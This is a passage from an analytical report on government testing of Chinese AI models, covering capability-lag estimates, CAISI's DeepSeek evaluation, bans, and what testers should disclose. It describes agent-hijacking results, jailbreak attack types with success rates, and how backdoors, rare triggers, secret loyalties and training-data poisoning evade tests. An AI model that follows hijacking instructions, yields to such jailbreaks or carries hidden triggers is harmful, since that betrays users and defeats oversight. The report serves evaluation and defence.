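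The measured gap also depends on which models count as the frontier. CAISI counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. Its chart for V4 Pro covered publicly released models, while the GLM-5.2 table includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 percentage points and the best publicly available model in the table, GPT-5.5, by 19. A lag in months is less sensitive to this choice because it depends on when an American model first reached GLM-5.2's level, not on how much better the newest one is.

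CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits, while the weights published by the developer, Z.ai, use 16. The compressed version needs about half the memory but can be slightly less accurate. CAISI chose it because Z.ai seems to offer customers the same version, and then checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. Both scores came from question-and-answer tests, though, and small errors could matter more when an agent has to take hundreds of steps in a row.

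The 5–10% that GLM-5.2 gained from Z.ai's mathematics prompt can be a large gain, because small differences in score near the top of the scale correspond to many points. A fall from 98% to 90% cuts the odds of success by a factor of more than five, which is about as large as the PortBench gap. A change in how the model formats its answers could therefore look like months of progress in mathematics.

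Equal token limits penalise a model that needs to think for longer to reach the same answer. CAISI allowed each model one million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. It counted all the text a model wrote but only a small fraction of the text it read. AISI checked for this effect on its short hacking tasks. It raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, used its full set of 96 tasks instead of 70, and found that the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

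The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts with different models. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. Neither institute has published a lag at equal cost, but it would probably be shorter, at least for tasks that the cheaper model solves some of the time.

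### The dispute over V4 Pro

CAISI attributed the difference between its estimate of V4 Pro's lag and DeepSeek's estimate of two months to the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro roughly matched the leading American models in CAISI's chart of the tests DeepSeek had reported, but fell behind them in its chart of tests DeepSeek had left out.

CAISI could be accused of picking its evidence in the same way, since the second chart shows only tests on which V4 Pro did badly. Its answer is that it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance. The scores partly support this, because the set includes tests on which V4 Pro did well. V4 Pro scored 96% on one mathematics benchmark, the same as GPT-5.5, and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks.

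A harder objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check the tests that matter most. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private questions and PortBench are valuable because developers have not seen them, but keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and used item response theory to estimate the full score of 32%. In May it promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its method. The July report on GLM-5.2 has a page on the method but only two sentences on PortBench.

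Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The newsletter issue *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described CAISI's result as a growing gap. AISI found the opposite for hacking, where the lag fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in 2026. The two findings cover different subjects, but they can also both be true of the same models. If American models improve faster each year, a Chinese model that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in points. CAISI itself wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. In July it added shaded bands around its trend lines to show which other lines would fit the data, so readers can judge whether the two lines are really moving apart.

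### Other estimates

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks, much as CAISI's scale does, and has used it to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind leading ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. When it instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag was six months.

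The same data give a third estimate. The open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI found that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The gap on this one index is therefore four, six or seven months, depending on how one defines catching up.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It estimated that open models lagged closed ones by only three months from January 2023 to October 2025, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The second gap is probably smaller partly because American companies such as Meta also released strong open-weight models in those years. Epoch AI also defined catching up more strictly in the Chinese comparison, where a score had to come within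 one point.

Epoch's daily averages also differ from CAISI's and AISI's results, which describe a model when it comes out. A model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

The next table compares the main estimates. Mozilla's figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November.

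| Source | What it compared | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models | Five subject areas | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | Overall; hacking | About 6; about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, to May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models | General index | 4 or 6 |
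| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese with best American models | General index | 7 on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models with the frontier | General | 3 to 6 |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, as does the range in UK AISI's earlier trends report, which relied on outside data. The agreement is reassuring, but the sources are not fully independent, because several public benchmarks appear in more than one of them. If open-weight developers tune their models to those benchmarks, all the estimates that use them will understate the gap. Epoch AI adds that American companies sometimes hold back their best models, which would also make the estimates too short.

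Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed by 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A small percentage can still mean a lag of months. On Epoch AI's index, where the best models scored just under 160 in May, an 8-point gap is only about 5% but corresponds to four months or more. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of the score means little, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

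Politicians and commentators can change their estimates of the gap faster than any of these measures change. In early July, The Next Web (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, considered GLM-5.2 roughly level with GPT-5.5. Weeks earlier, he had estimated the American lead at six to nine months. CAISI's report, published later that month, was closer to his earlier estimate, with GPT-5.5 scoring nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench and PortBench.

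The gap appears to have grown in the autumn, according to the newest figures. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November the leading American model on Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the increase comes from that change. Tom's Hardware also estimated that the lag could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made distillation more difficult. This is a forecast based on supplies of chips and data, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for a Chinese model released since the restrictions tightened.

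## Testing models that are already in wide use

A capability lag helps officials plan their defences, but it is little help to a company that has already built a Chinese model into its product and needs to know whether the model is safe to keep using. CAISI first published evidence on this on September 30, 2025, in its evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The oldest, R1, had been out for more than eight months.

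A test this late can't keep a dangerous model out of circulation, so it can only affect what people do with the model afterwards. There is fairly little evidence that CAISI's report had that effect.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. According to NIST, some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' services. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of the other three.

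The table shows some of the results. The jailbreak figures come from NIST and the rest from Ticong's account of the full report.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software faults repaired (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63–67% |
| Hijacking tests in which the agent tried to leak two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
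| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers in English that matched misleading Chinese Communist Party claims | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

In the hijacking tests, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

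A ratio of 12 would matter little if the rates were 1.2% and 0.1%. The figures for login codes suggest the real difference was much larger, although they are for R1, not R1-0528. They also show that the American models were not safe. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

The jailbreak result matters less for an open-weight model, even though it looks more dramatic. Anyone who downloads the model can get around its safeguards without a jailbreak, as CAISI acknowledged in its later report on GLM-5.2. The jailbreak rate matters most to a company that offers the public a chatbot based on DeepSeek, because its customers can't change the weights but can type in a jailbreak. The comparison may slightly favour the American models, because three of the four are hosted and their developers' filters may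 have blocked some requests.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The testers used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. If each model answered each question once, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated these narratives in about 23 answers in Chinese and about ten in English, while the American models did so in four to six. The difference in English would be only a few answers.

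CAISI's finding on cost contradicted DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, did the same work for 35% less on average than V3.1. DeepSeek had lower list prices, but Ticong explained that retries and extra passes used up much of the saving. The finding was out of date within about seven months. When CAISI tested V4 Pro in 2026, it was cheaper than the best-value American model on most tasks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

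CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. According to Ticong, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model handled in its first month.

### Taiwan's tests of a model and of five apps

Taiwan has also tested DeepSeek. After the digital ministry announced an evaluation in February 2025, the National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS) tested the downloadable version of the model with 500 of its own jailbreak prompts. NICS's short, undated report, *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*, gives a defence rate for each kind of attack, which is the share of attacks the model resisted.

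| Attack | What the attacker does | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | Writes the start of a passage and has the model finish it | 20–32% |
| Running code | Puts the request into code for the model to interpret | 40–50% |
| Role play | Asks the model to play a character | 50–58% |
| Claiming authority | Poses as an administrator or regulator | 50–82% |

Even the weakest type of attack worked about one time in five, and the strongest worked at least two times in three. But NICS published no results for other models, so its figures can't show whether DeepSeek was worse than its competitors. CAISI's comparison, which used different prompts, suggests that it was. NICS noted that Meta offers Llama Guard, a separate filter that companies can run alongside a downloaded model, and that DeepSeek did not seem to offer anything similar. NICS therefore considered the downloadable version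 of DeepSeek riskier than the online one.

NICS advised companies not to use the model and told research organisations to add their own protections. Two of its reasons were that the Chinese government can obtain data from servers and that DeepSeek might raise its prices. Those are problems with a hosted service, and they did not apply to the model NICS had tested, which a company can download and run on its own computers.

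The NICS report did not cover whether the app sent users' data back to the company, the question the ministry had stressed in February. The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's intelligence service, examined that question in a November 2025 report on five Chinese apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. Inspectors checked the apps against 15 security indicators, in categories such as data collection, data transmission, excessive permissions and access to biometric data.

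According to the Taipei Times, Tongyi violated 11 of the indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. The apps commonly asked for users' locations, collected screenshots and made users accept unreasonable privacy terms. The totals don't show which app failed on data transmission, so they only partly answer the ministry's question.

The inspectors also checked what the apps' models wrote, using ten indicators from Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. They found that the models tended to take Beijing's position on Taiwan, avoided words such as "democracy", and could in some circumstances help an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

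DeepSeek did best of the five on app security, yet it was the only one that Taiwan had banned from government devices at the time, according to the same article. Soon afterwards, deputy digital minister Isabel Hou told legislators that government agencies could not use any Chinese AI apps and that a wider ban was an option, the Taipei Times reported. The inspection may have led the government to extend its ban unusually quickly, or Hou may have been describing a rule that already existed.

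### Why testing the weights is different from testing the app

NICS tested a model, while the National Security Bureau tested products that contain one. An app can protect or mishandle personal data whether or not its model is dangerous. The next table shows which questions each kind of test can answer.

| Question | Testing downloaded weights | Testing the app or hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Does user data go to the developer? | Can't answer | Testers can check the app's permissions and network traffic |
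| Can users get harmful answers? | Yes, for a copy without added filters | Yes, for that service as it was that day |
| Can an attacker hijack an agent? | Yes, with the agent software that the testers used | Yes, for the developer's own agent |
| Does the model have a political slant? | Yes, because any slant must come from the model | Yes, but the host's filters may be the cause |
| Will the result hold next month? | Yes, for the same copy | Perhaps not, since the host can change the service |

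People often confuse these tests in public debate. An American hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers has reason to worry about the hijacking result, but not about how DeepSeek's app handles location data. The reverse is true for an employee who has installed the app on a personal phone.

### Decisions that can still change

Testing a model after it is in wide use can still affect purchasing. A government can refuse to buy a product based on the model or stop using one it already has, and a company can switch to a different model. Switching is fairly easy if the model only drafts replies to customers, but harder if the company has spent months training it on its own data.

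A company that wants to keep using the model can add protections, such as running a filter like Llama Guard over every request and answer, or requiring a person's approval before an agent sends money or data. If the model's weights are open, outsiders can also try to fix the model itself. Huawei and Zhejiang University modified DeepSeek-R1 to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong.

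Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested products based on Chinese models and found that developers struggled to remove official Chinese narratives, according to its report *Guided Intelligence*. A filter can detect a request for bomb-making instructions much more easily than a slanted account of Taiwan's history.

Late results can also help defenders, even those who will never use the model. A bank that knows how well a downloadable model can hack has a better idea of what its attackers can do. In the autumn of 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. By then, CAISI had been measuring the hacking ability of DeepSeek's models for a year, but it is unclear whether any of the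 victims had used its results.

### What changed after the DeepSeek report

Use of Chinese models seems to have grown rapidly despite CAISI's report, which suggests that the report did not put many companies off them. Chinese models handled an estimated 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026). Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reported that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

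OpenRouter's figures are only a rough guide to use across the economy, but the number of modified models also suggests that use is spreading. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counted more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face built from Alibaba's Qwen family.

CAISI's report may still have had an effect, because use might have grown even faster without it. The report also covered only DeepSeek, so a company that took it seriously could have moved to Qwen or Kimi, which would still count as Chinese in these figures.

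#### The order to remove DeepSeek

Many of the federal government's restrictions on DeepSeek came before CAISI published anything. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking it on January 28, 2025, eight days after R1's release, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, told its staff in March not to use it. Congress restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems late in 2025, soon after CAISI's report, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The report may have prompted this restriction, but the timing doesn't prove it.

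The broadest restriction came on July 24, 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order June 26, but the other accounts place it in July. The order also covers other companies' tools that use DeepSeek. It excludes national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) will review it every year.

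DHS made the order public only on October 19. China's commerce ministry protested the next day, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That window closed in late September, about four weeks before DHS published the order, so companies that sell DeepSeek-based tools to the government had no chance to ask their agency customers to request one.

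Most of DHS's reasons concerned DeepSeek's own service. DHS said the company's servers are in China, that it collects personal data when people create accounts, and that Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type. It also cited research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses.

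CAISI's evaluation seems to have played little part in the DHS order. Neither CyberScoop nor MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* mentioned it when describing the reasons for the order. The closest match to CAISI's findings is a warning, reported by MeriTalk, that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. This is a little strange, because CAISI had better evidence for the most far-reaching part of the order. The privacy arguments don't justify removing a tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server. The finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions would have been a much stronger argument for removing such a tool.

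#### The House report on American companies

CAISI's work had its clearest effect in Congress. When two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026, they cited "federal testing" that had found Chinese models repeating approved narratives far more often than American ones. They did not name CAISI, but its evaluation had made the same comparison. The committees wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and in July to DoorDash, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

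Their report, published on November 20, 2026, describes how the companies between them used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Airbnb said it mostly used American models and ran the Chinese ones only through approved providers based in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Cursor had more than a million daily users, according to the committees' letter to Anysphere, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*.

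Uren reported that all three companies told the committees they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. They did not list safety test results, though they didn't ignore security. DoorDash, for example, said it treated a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and ran several overlapping safeguards.

One company, Anysphere, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This suggests that it was worried about what governments might do rather than about a test result. Its new owner, SpaceX, also has a commercial reason to switch, because it develops its own Grok models.

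The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also proposed a national programme for American open-weight models that would include shared evaluation infrastructure. Another group of recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", covers tracking which models are in use.

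If Congress adopted the ban, the government could not use a Chinese model even if it passed every test, so tests would mainly help private companies. Supporters of the ban can reply that the government cannot wait to evaluate each new release separately. According to Outlook India, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) told CNBC that publishing findings about security risks, together with purchasing rules, would work better than a general ban. Chan said that banning software anyone can download might violate constitutional free speech protections. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) also argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for better evidence.

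### Whether a late test is worth doing

One objection to this testing is that it comes too late. When CAISI published its report, R1 was already on a great many computers, and anyone who wanted to misuse it had had eight months to do so. The three models and the finding on cost would also soon be outdated.

The objection is weaker because users usually have no other safety results to rely on. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release. For 813 models, the researchers found no safety disclosure. A government test published months after a model's release is therefore likely to be one of the first public safety results for that model, and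 often the only one.

The count leaves out any tests that the companies may have run privately. SemiAnalysis did not publish a comparable figure for American developers, although the largest ones do release safety reports with some major models. SemiAnalysis also seems to have counted each release equally, so a minor variant that few people used would count as much as R1. But the leading models did little better, since no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks.

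The objection also assumes that most people have already decided whether to use the model, but CAISI's download figures suggest otherwise. Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew almost elevenfold between January and September 2025, so the great majority of people who had downloaded them by September must have done so after January. A test in February would have reached most of them in time. This is a good argument for testing sooner, but it also means a late test can still reach many future users if the model keeps spreading.

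Late results also help evaluators judge newer models. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, it found the model about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, according to NIST. Without the earlier DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI would have had no Chinese-language score for comparison.

The objection is right that published findings won't stop criminals from using a useful model, and that a small centre can cover only a small share of models. CAISI has published results for eight Chinese models, fewer than one in a hundred of those SemiAnalysis counted.

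### Planted behaviour that tests may miss

Testing a model after it is in wide use can at least be thorough, because testers have the weights and plenty of time. But even a thorough benchmark can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. The House committees warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three kinds of hidden influence. A political slant is the easiest to find, because it affects many ordinary answers and testers can ask about the relevant subjects. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The hardest to find would be a "secret loyalty", in which a model worked towards someone else's goals in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for this,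 but future ones may have them.

Backdoors are hard to find partly because a test is unlikely to include the trigger. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 500 prompts has only about a 5% chance of including it. An attacker can make the trigger much rarer. If it is a phrase of five words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. The tester would also have to notice that something had gone wrong. If the trigger makes the model write code with a subtle security flaw, the result looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

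One of the models that CAISI tested, DeepSeek's R1, has already had this problem. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, and DeepSeek trained R1 on it, which let users get past the model's safeguards. NIST's summary of the evaluation does not mention this. The researcher was one person with no access to DeepSeek, so a backdoor in a Chinese model is not necessarily the work of its developer or the Chinese state.

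Creating a backdoor may not take much text, either. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create one in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are much smaller than R1, so the number might be different for a model of its size.

Uren pointed out that any AI system has risks that are hard to detect, wherever it was built. That is true technically, but a government might still worry more about a developer that a rival state can legally compel to cooperate. That worry depends on a judgement about motives, which benchmarks cannot measure.

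Some checks can help, but each covers only part of the problem. DoorDash compares the files it downloads with cryptographic hashes, which work like the checksums testers use to identify a copy. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but not what the developer put in it. DoorDash also accepts only secure file formats. This prevents hidden malware, one of DHS's worries, from running when someone opens a file, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

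Testers who have a model's weights can search them for signs of tampering, which they can't do with a hosted model. But they usually can't check the training data for poisoned documents, because the developer keeps it private. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these methods underdeveloped. They also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions. DoorDash does a simple version of this by treating a model's outputs as untrusted. This can stop some attacks even if nobody finds the backdoor, and it works the same way for American models.

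## What to publish and what to withhold

Testers who find a backdoor in a model have to decide how much to reveal about their method. Other researchers need the details to check the finding, but people who plant backdoors could use the same details to hide the next one. Government testers face a similar choice about almost everything a test produces.

### What a government can disclose

The table lists six kinds of information, with the choices CAISI made in its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 and the choices UK AISI and CAISI made in their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

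| Information | Who gains from it | Main risk | GLM-5.2 report | Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Buyers, legislators, defenders | Criminals learn which model to choose | Published | Published for two tests |
| Tasks | Researchers who want to repeat the test | Developers train on them | Public for eight of nine capability benchmarks | Public for one of two tests |
| Prompts, including attacks | Developers fixing a weakness, researchers | Readers reuse the attacks | One mathematics prompt | None |
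| Settings | Anyone looking for mistakes | Very little | About two pages | Token limit and number of attempts |
| Names of comparison models | Anyone interpreting a score | Companies dislike the ranking | Published | American models unnamed |
| Raw transcripts | Researchers looking for errors and cheating | They may contain working attacks | Not published | Not published |

Test settings are the easiest to publish. CAISI listed the chips it ran GLM-5.2 on and its formula for counting tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23 of a token, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads two million, of which 500,000 are new, therefore uses 255,000 tokens of its budget. A developer who thinks this formula is unfair to its model can show by how much.

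Eight of the nine benchmarks that CAISI used to measure GLM-5.2's abilities are public. The exception is PortBench, CAISI's software test. But all three benchmarks that CAISI built for security and safeguards are private. HijackEval tests agent hijacking in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents, and the other two contain malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions. Outsiders can therefore repeat most of CAISI's ability tests but few of its safety tests, and the safety results are the ones that officials cite when they call a foreign model dangerous.

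Even a short description of a private test helps readers interpret the results. CAISI disclosed that its hacking test has 30 requests. If a model complied with three, its true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, so readers know not to make much of small differences. CAISI did not give the number of biology questions, so readers can't do the same calculation for them.

If testers don't name the models they use for comparison, readers may not be able to track changes from one report to the next. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Readers can't tell whether these are the American models in the GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, so they can't use the two documents to see whether the gap between Chinese and American models changed. It is hard to see what the omission protected,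 because the GLM-5.2 report had already named three American models and given their scores without filters.

Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, would be the most useful to researchers. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Transcripts would also show whether a model cheated. But transcripts of successful hacking tests contain working attacks, and transcripts of PortBench tasks reveal the tasks. Publishing an attack is less risky when the flaw it uses is already known. Lee and Brumley published records of models' attempts on ExploitBench, so CAISI could probably publish at least some of its own ExploitBench transcripts.

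### The security case for withholding

Publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop exploits in ten tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. A criminal who reads this learns not to mention the purpose. The harm is probably small, since anyone could discover this by using the model for an afternoon.

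The attacks CAISI creates itself are more sensitive. Its HijackEval software writes an attack, tries it on the model, and keeps searching for a better one. CAISI published how often the best attack worked after each attempt, but not the text of the attacks. Some of the attacks might also work on agents built on other models, and the companies running those agents could not all protect them at once. Publishing the biology test would be worse, because the questions would show which steps towards a weapon the government considers important, and a model's answers might be usable instructions.

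Publishing a private benchmark also lets developers train on it, so testers then have to write a new one.

But PortBench may be less secret than it seems. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, while it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks passed through computers that CAISI doesn't control. If any developer could have seen them, it was an American one. There is no evidence that a company trained on them, and business contracts usually prohibit it. CAISI could settle the question by publishing the terms the hosts agreed to.

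Results can also reveal what a government can detect. If CAISI searched a model for backdoors, found none, and published its method, a developer who had planted one would learn that the method had missed it. The classified process for unreleased models raises a similar problem, because a company that knew the test could train its model to score just below the threshold. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office.

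These arguments are strong for backdoors, biological weapons and unreleased models, but weak for the hacking score of a model that anyone can download, because the Chinese government doesn't need CAISI to find out how well a Chinese model can hack.

### Why secrecy makes a result less convincing

A result that nobody else can check mostly persuades people who already trust the tester. For example, a buyer might think a foreign model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The buyer trusts the testers and expects them to condemn 95% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. If the testers condemn the model, the buyer should think there is a 95% chance that it is unsafe.

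A second buyer suspects that the testers want to promote domestic companies and that they would call a safe foreign model unsafe 60% of the time. For this buyer, the same report raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to only 61%. A favourable report would be more convincing, raising the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 89%. This is why CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap for its ability adds more to the centre's credibility than another finding that a Chinese model is weak.

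The second buyer would believe a bad report if someone independent could repeat the test. Governments already test some other products in the open, and the Associated Press pointed to the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. AI testers can't copy this completely, because a developer that trains on published questions may improve only its model's score, while a carmaker that designs for a published crash test usually makes the car safer in that kind of crash.

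### Ways to publish part of a test

One compromise is to publish some of a benchmark's tasks and withhold the rest, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the benchmark's "semi-private" set, which only a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

Publishing a sample of a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders check that the test is sensible, but gives them only a rough check on the score. If a model solves 40% of 300 tasks and the testers publish a random 60, an outsider who repeats those 60 should expect a score within about 11 points of the full result. That would expose a claim of 40% if the true score were 60%, but not if it were 45%. Testers could make the check much more precise by also publishing which of the 60 tasks the model solved.

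Another option is for someone else to test the same model. UK AISI and CAISI both studied GLM-5.2's hacking skill in July 2026. The two institutes work together, so they aren't fully independent, but they used mostly different tests and their estimates of the model's lag overlapped.

Outside researchers can replicate the Chinese half of a comparison more easily than the American half. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but CAISI tested the American models with their filters switched off, and ordinary researchers don't have that access. A university could therefore confirm GLM-5.2's score but couldn't check how far it trails the American models.

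Governments can also share results privately with the developer. UK AISI does this with American companies, which are foreign to Britain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. NIST says its agreements with developers support "voluntary product improvements". The drawback of sharing results privately is that the developer decides what the public sees.

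Telling a developer privately about a flaw does less good when people have already downloaded the model. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the company first and publish after a set time, often 90 days, so that the company can release a fix. A developer can't fix copies of a model that people already have, so there is less reason to wait and more reason to warn companies that use it. Z.ai might still want to see the hijacking attacks that worked on GLM-5.2 before it trains the model's successor, but there is no public sign that CAISI has a way to share them with Z.ai.

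Allies can share material that neither would publish. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, combined a public benchmark with UK AISI's private network. A government can also put the sensitive part of a report in a classified annex. Legislators with clearance can then check whether the annex supports the public summary, but everyone else has to trust them.

A more ambitious idea is to let outsiders run checks on a secret benchmark without seeing the questions. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without the owner handing it over. Their work might eventually make such checks possible.

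### Was the DeepSeek report political?

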